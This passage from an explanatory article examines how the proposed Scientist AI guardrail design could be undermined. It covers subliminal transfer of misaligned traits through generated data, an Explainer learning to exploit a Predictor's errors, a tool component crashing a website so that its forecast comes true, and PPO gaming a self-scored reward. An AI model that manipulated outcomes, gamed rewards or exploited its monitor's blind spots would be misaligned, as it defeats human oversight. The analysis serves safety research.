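The assumption about total risk is substantial because small increases can add up. Suppose 100 released answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects accumulate. The total rise is 5, which takes a risk of 0.1% to 13%, even though every answer would have passed a threshold of 0.1 on the increase in log-odds.

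The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than the truth, so a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The theorem does not cover misuse or ordinary uncoordinated mistakes.

### Intractable posteriors and competition

Critics can object that a safety case shouldn't depend on a posterior that nobody can compute. Bengio and colleagues answer that their accuracy claims apply in the limit of abundant data and computation, and that approximation errors don't by themselves give a system a reason to steer the world. In the meantime, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. They are right about steering, but setting those margins requires error estimates that the design still lacks. A guardrail can also fail through overconfidence alone.

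A commercial objection is that developers will prefer agents trained by reinforcement learning because such agents can do more. The 2026 paper replies that other software can take the actions, while the Predictor supplies only the forecasts. It also argues that the marked data lose no information, because the Predictor could recover what an ordinary language model learns by estimating the probability that a text continues with a given word. The paper offers no experiments on this.

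Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could use the same networks and raw data as current models, at a similar cost, and might reason better because its arguments have to fit together. Using it to guard another company's agent could roughly double the computing cost, since someone would have to train both. Bengio thinks a guardrail could need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. But the 2025 proposal says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find its blind spots.

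The mathematical guarantees apply only to a Predictor trained from scratch. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, far too little to train a leading model. It planned to start with small models and to fine-tune existing ones, and Bengio acknowledged that the guarantees would not cover the fine-tuned models.

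## Keeping the world model apart from outcome-trained reasoners

A developer who trains a Predictor with a proper score may still want the mathematical and programming skill that outcome rewards have produced. An outcome-trained model, called a reasoner here, could pass on that skill through the Predictor's starting weights, its training data, the explanations it evaluates or the tools it consults. Any of these routes can also make the Predictor overconfident. Choosing among its saved versions on accuracy alone can do the same, because this can bring in habits from outcome training.

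### Starting from a reasoner's weights

The easiest way to get the skill is to fine-tune an existing model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to do this in the short term. They would fine-tune a frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it as a guardrail. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues ruled out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model. This was only partly a reversal, because the 2025 plan already called for training the long-term system from scratch, to avoid the risks of reinforcement learning and the tendency to imitate people. In the 2026 paper, they still allow fine-tuned versions as experiments, to test whether the new training makes a model safer or better at reasoning.

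Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training should start from random weights because a random network has no coherent goals. Pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The weights of an outcome-trained reasoner, by contrast, have already had many updates toward committed answers.

The safety theorem also requires training to start from a randomly initialised network. In its bound, C × R, the factor R is a share of random starting networks, so it can only be 0 or 1 if training always starts from one fixed network. The theorem also requires that training never produce a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. Training from a single fixed network violates this condition as soon as the weights change.

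Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether a model trained to act can go back to predicting. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned on human preferences. On nine collections of text, the tuned versions predicted the next token worse than their base models, even on assistant dialogue. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on each type of text, and the tuned versions still did worse.

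The tuned models were more certain than the base models only on text they had written themselves, where they gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain. They also repeated themselves. The most common 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive words or tokens) appeared in an average of 60 out of 100 responses to the same prompt.

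Li and colleagues think the trade-off may be fundamental for a network of fixed size. An agent that writes a long text or carries out a plan does better if it can predict its own later steps, so it keeps to a narrow range of them, whereas a world model has to preserve all the uncertainty in what people might write. Li and colleagues suggest combining two models so that the agent can use the world model as a simulator, which is similar to how Scientist AI divides the work.

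This evidence is now mainly historical. It covers only two model families, and it involves human ratings rather than 0/1 grades. Chat models like these also learn from example dialogues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Newer experiments with outcome rewards had mixed results. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, outcome training made forecasts clearly worse in only one of four settings. Damani and colleagues used later training to correct most, but not all, of an outcome-trained model's miscalibration. Neither group repeated Li and colleagues' test of whether further training with log loss restores general prediction.

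*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) provides a method for such a test, although it studies the opposite question. At 710 decision points in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it compares the log-probability a model gives to the true next observation with that of a mismatched one, keeping the task, history and action the same. Running this comparison before and after outcome training would show whether a model had lost knowledge of what its actions do. It would not detect all overconfidence, because a model could rank the true observation higher every time and still give it too much probability.

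Sharing one network between a reasoner and a Predictor creates the same problem while both are still learning. A gradient mask controls which tokens each reward applies to, but both rewards still change the same weights. Using two networks guards against this, but the Predictor then has to learn from scratch what the reasoner has already learned.

### Training on what a reasoner writes

A Predictor with its own weights can still learn from a reasoner's output. Scientist AI's distinction between facts and reported claims suggests how to record that output. If the reasoner asserts that a conjecture is true, the data should record that this model made the claim on a certain date. If the reasoner writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the proven statement can enter the data as a fact.

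If a program passes 40 tests, only the test results should be treated as fact, not the program's correctness. Similarly, a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, so an English translation of it should remain a claim unless someone has checked the translation too.

With enough checked cases, the Predictor can learn how far to trust a reasoner that always sounds certain. Repeated answers from the same reasoner are harder to handle. Suppose the reasoner answers a yes/no question the same way ten times. If the Predictor starts at even odds and treats the answers as ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each answer and ends at about 58 to 1, or 98%. But outcome training makes a model likely to repeat the same answer, so the ten samples may contain little more information than one, and the right probability may still be close to 60%. The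 records should therefore show which model gave each answer, and the Predictor has to learn how strongly that model's answers depend on one another.

Checked proofs can mislead too, because only solved problems produce them. Suppose a reasoner tries 1,000 conjectures, half of them true. It proves 300 of the true ones and refutes 100 of the false ones, so 75% of the 400 settled conjectures are true. A Predictor that treated these as a fair sample would give a new conjecture of the same kind a 75% probability of being true, when it should give 50%. For the 600 unsettled conjectures, the correct probability is only 33%, since 200 of them are true.

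The exact posterior would correct for this selection. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of which statement to record as a variable and condition on that choice as well as on the statement's truth. A trained network can learn the correction only if the data show how the selection works, so the developer should also record failures, such as "this model searched for 50,000 tokens and found no proof". But failures alone don't reveal how many of the unsolved conjectures are true. The developer could try to settle a random sample of them with a method that uses more resources, but some would probably remain open.

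Generated data can also transmit traits that a reader wouldn't notice in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, and the effect appeared with code and chains of thought as well as numbers.

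The researchers did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs. Random starting weights therefore give a Predictor some protection against hidden traits in a reasoner's output.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out traits passing between networks with different starting weights, and the experiments didn't test whether overconfidence passes in this way. Overconfidence can also spread openly, when a network learns to imitate overconfident text. Marking the text as a particular model's claims should help the Predictor attribute the habit to that model, but nobody has shown that this keeps the habit out of its predictions about other sources.

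The marking program is another weak point. Bengio and colleagues expect to automate the marking, and they acknowledge that the program will make occasional errors and could itself be attacked. If a reasoner did the marking and recorded some of its own unproven claims as facts, the Predictor would learn to treat those claims as certain.

### Biased proposals

A reasoner could also serve as the Explainer, or as a source of ideas for it. Suppose two explanations of the data are equally likely, and they give some event probabilities of 90% and 10%. The correct forecast is 50%. If a proposer offers the 90% explanation nine times out of ten and the program simply averages the results, the forecast is

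0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Reweighting corrects this by dividing each explanation's posterior probability by the rate at which the proposer offers it. The common explanation gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the rare one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is then

0.9 × 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 50%

The drawback is extra noise. By a standard measure, 100 samples from this proposer are about as informative as 36 from one that proposes both explanations equally often. In practice the program can usually compute the posterior probabilities only up to a common factor, so it has to divide by the total weight of its samples. With 20 samples, there is a 12% chance that the rarely proposed explanation never appears, in which case the forecast is 90%.

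Outcome training can make this much worse. If the proposer generates the second explanation only once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of including it. If the proposer never generates it, reweighting can't help, and nothing in the samples shows that an explanation is missing.

Scientist AI has a different protection, because the Predictor judges whatever the Explainer proposes. In the example, the Explainer might propose "the first explanation is correct". The Predictor gives this 50%, so the forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, however often the Explainer makes the proposal. A different statement should lead to the same result. If the Predictor gives another statement 80%, and gives the event 55% if that statement is true and 30% if it is false, the forecast is

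0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 50%

This is the law of total probability. If the Predictor's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, the Explainer can't change the forecast by choosing one statement over another.

A real Predictor won't be fully coherent. Suppose it mistakenly gives the event a 75% probability instead of 55% when the second statement is true. The forecast through that statement rises to 66%, while the forecast through the first stays at 50%, so the Explainer's choice of statement now affects the forecast. If 20 statements lead to forecasts with independent errors of about 5 percentage points, an Explainer that always picks the statement with the highest forecast will be about 9 points too high on average, while one that picks at random will be right on average.

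How the developer trains the Explainer therefore matters even when the Predictor makes the final forecast. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training the Explainer to produce short explanations that reduce a forecast's uncertainty. This would favour informative statements if the Predictor is coherent, but it could also favour statements that elicit overconfident forecasts if the Predictor is incoherent. Outcome rewards create a similar risk if they train the Explainer to push forecasts toward a committed answer.

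Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator, their name for the Explainer, need not meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, and that it doesn't matter if it sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare the arrangement to proof systems, in which a limited verifier can benefit from the output of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison supports the division of labour, but a proof verifier applies exact rules, while the Predictor is a neural network that makes errors. A powerful Explainer trained against the Predictor may learn to exploit those errors.

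The program can reduce the danger by obtaining forecasts through several randomly chosen statements and withholding the answer if the forecasts disagree widely. Training can also penalise such disagreements. Both methods cover only the statements the program tries, and the results of Finzi and colleagues on one-way functions suggest that no efficient Predictor can be coherent everywhere. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a coherent Predictor can still be wrong.

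### Training a proposer to sample in proportion

A proposer that offered each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability would need no reweighting. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained language models to do this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Their paper treats a chain of thought Z as a hidden step between a question X and an answer Y. The target is

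q(Z) ∝ p(X, Z, Y)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text and q is the probability that the proposer writes Z. The right-hand side is easy to calculate for any given chain, but sampling chains in these proportions is hard because there are too many to list.

The training loss compares pairs of texts. If R is the target score on the right-hand side, and a long chain begins with the words of a short one, their part of the loss is

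(log [q(long)/q(short)] − log [R(long)/R(short)])²

If the short chain scores 3 and the long one scores 2, the loss is zero when the proposer writes the short chain 1.5 times as often as the long one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same target if it penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model. If the reward is log p(Y | X, Z) and the penalty has strength 1, the best policy samples each chain in proportion to its reference probability times p(Y | X, Z), which is again proportional to the posterior. Hu and colleagues note that their loss is equivalent to an objective from reinforcement learning that rewards entropy. The choice of target therefore matters more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

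In their simplest test, the researchers asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. They then trained it with PPO, giving every valid number the same reward. It learned to write valid numbers but still favoured some of them, because equal rewards don't push the model to change the numbers' relative probabilities. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

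In a harder test, the model solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. It trained on problems with three or four numbers, using 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
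| Supervised training | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The large lead over PPO is weak evidence about outcome rewards, because the score came from the language model's own probabilities, not from a program that checked the answer. PPO found texts that scored highly but didn't use the calculator correctly, and a 0/1 grader would have rejected many of them. The test also measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that the proposer offered explanations in the right proportions.

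Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves sampling but not the language model's knowledge, and that it doesn't address miscalibration. If an overconfident Predictor gives an explanation 99% when the correct probability is 50%, a perfect GFlowNet proposer will sample it 99% of the time. Hu and colleagues also say that finding good chains remains an open problem. The loss can't correct the probability of an explanation never sampled during training, unless the network generalises from similar ones.

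A reasoner might help with that search. The GFlowNet loss can be zero for every chain at once, so training can use chains from any source that covers the possibilities. Hu and colleagues trained on current samples, more varied samples and a store of earlier ones. A developer could add a reasoner's chains to that store and train with the same loss, which would set their probabilities. In principle, the reasoner's preference for some chains would affect how quickly training finds each explanation, but not how often the trained proposer generates it. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

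### Tool calls

The Predictor could also leave problem-solving to tools such as calculators, search engines and proof checkers, or to a separate reasoner. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it reduces the error in the answer to the current question. The Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on, and any new document must first go through the marking process. If a learned component chooses the calls, it must be judged by how much they improve the Predictor's training objective, not by their effect on the world.

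If a calculator finds a digit that the Predictor could not compute, the log loss falls, so the component should get credit for the call. But a call can also lower the loss by changing the outcome. If the question is whether a website will crash tomorrow, a component with access to the site could send enough requests to crash it and make a confident "yes" correct. Training would reward those calls if the developer scored the forecast against what happens next. The developer can prevent this by training the component only on questions whose answers are already on file, because no call can change those answers.

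The weakness is that the program can't calculate the improvement for a user's new question, because it doesn't have the posterior. Using the Predictor's confidence instead would reward the component for finding ten web pages that all copy the same mistake. The component therefore has to learn from old questions which calls tend to help, and its choices on new questions may be wrong. Restricting tools to reading and calculation would limit the damage from a bad choice.

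Using a reasoner as a tool keeps its weights separate from the Predictor's, but the Predictor still has to judge how much the reasoner's answers should change its probabilities. Suppose the Predictor gives A 60% on a question with two possible answers, and a reasoner that is right 80% of the time on such questions answers A. If the reasoner's errors are independent of the Predictor's evidence, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and A's probability becomes 86%. If the reasoner has only used the same evidence and chosen the likelier answer, the probability should stay at 60%. The surrounding program must also report every call. If it calls the reasoner repeatedly and passes on only the answers that agree with one another, the Predictor will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

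### Choosing which version to keep

Developers often save many versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest test accuracy. This can undo the benefit of training with a proper score, even if every update used one. Suppose one checkpoint is right on 80.5% of yes/no questions and always assigns its answers 99% probability, while another is right on 80% and always assigns 80%. Their average log losses are 0.91 and 0.50, where lower is better. Choosing by accuracy selects the overconfident checkpoint, although on a test of 1,000 questions a difference of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance.

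Such cases are realistic, since Bereket and Leskovec's models had nearly identical accuracy but very different calibration. The safeguard is to choose a Predictor by its proper score on questions not used in training. A separate log score on questions about rare harms would help catch a Predictor that rounds small risks down to zero.

Bengio and colleagues require the choice to depend only on measurements from the fixed dataset. A test of accuracy can meet this requirement and still favour overconfidence, so the developer also needs the proper score. If the developer compares many checkpoints on the same questions, the best result will be partly due to luck, so the developer also needs a final test on new questions to measure the chosen checkpoint's real quality.

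Over the longer term, developers could select for consequences across generations of models, even if every training run followed the rules. Bengio and colleagues allow observations made after release to enter a later dataset as ordinary records. But developers will also see which Predictors users liked and which sold well, and they may keep the designs behind them.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

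Researchers have tested some of these safeguards separately, mostly on small models or for other purposes.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Random starting weights for the Predictor | Proposed; no results from a full Predictor |
| Different base models, to block hidden traits | Tested by Cloud and colleagues, but not for overconfidence |
| Marking a reasoner's claims and checked proofs | Proposed; no experimental results |
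| Reweighting proposals | Follows from probability theory if the proposer can offer every explanation that matters |
| GFlowNet training of a proposer | Tested by Hu and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion weights |
| Truth values from the Predictor | Follows from probability theory if the Predictor is coherent |
| Judging tool calls by the training objective | Proposed; no experimental results |
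| Choosing checkpoints by a proper score | Possible with existing tests; not tested as part of Scientist AI |

Bengio and colleagues leave tests of the marking process and epistemic caution to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is still being built and that they plan to test each component at increasing scale. Testing components separately could miss a strong proposer exploiting a Predictor's errors. A direct test would pair one Predictor with several Explainers, some trained on outcome rewards and some not, and check whether the Predictor's forecasts stay the same and remain calibrated.
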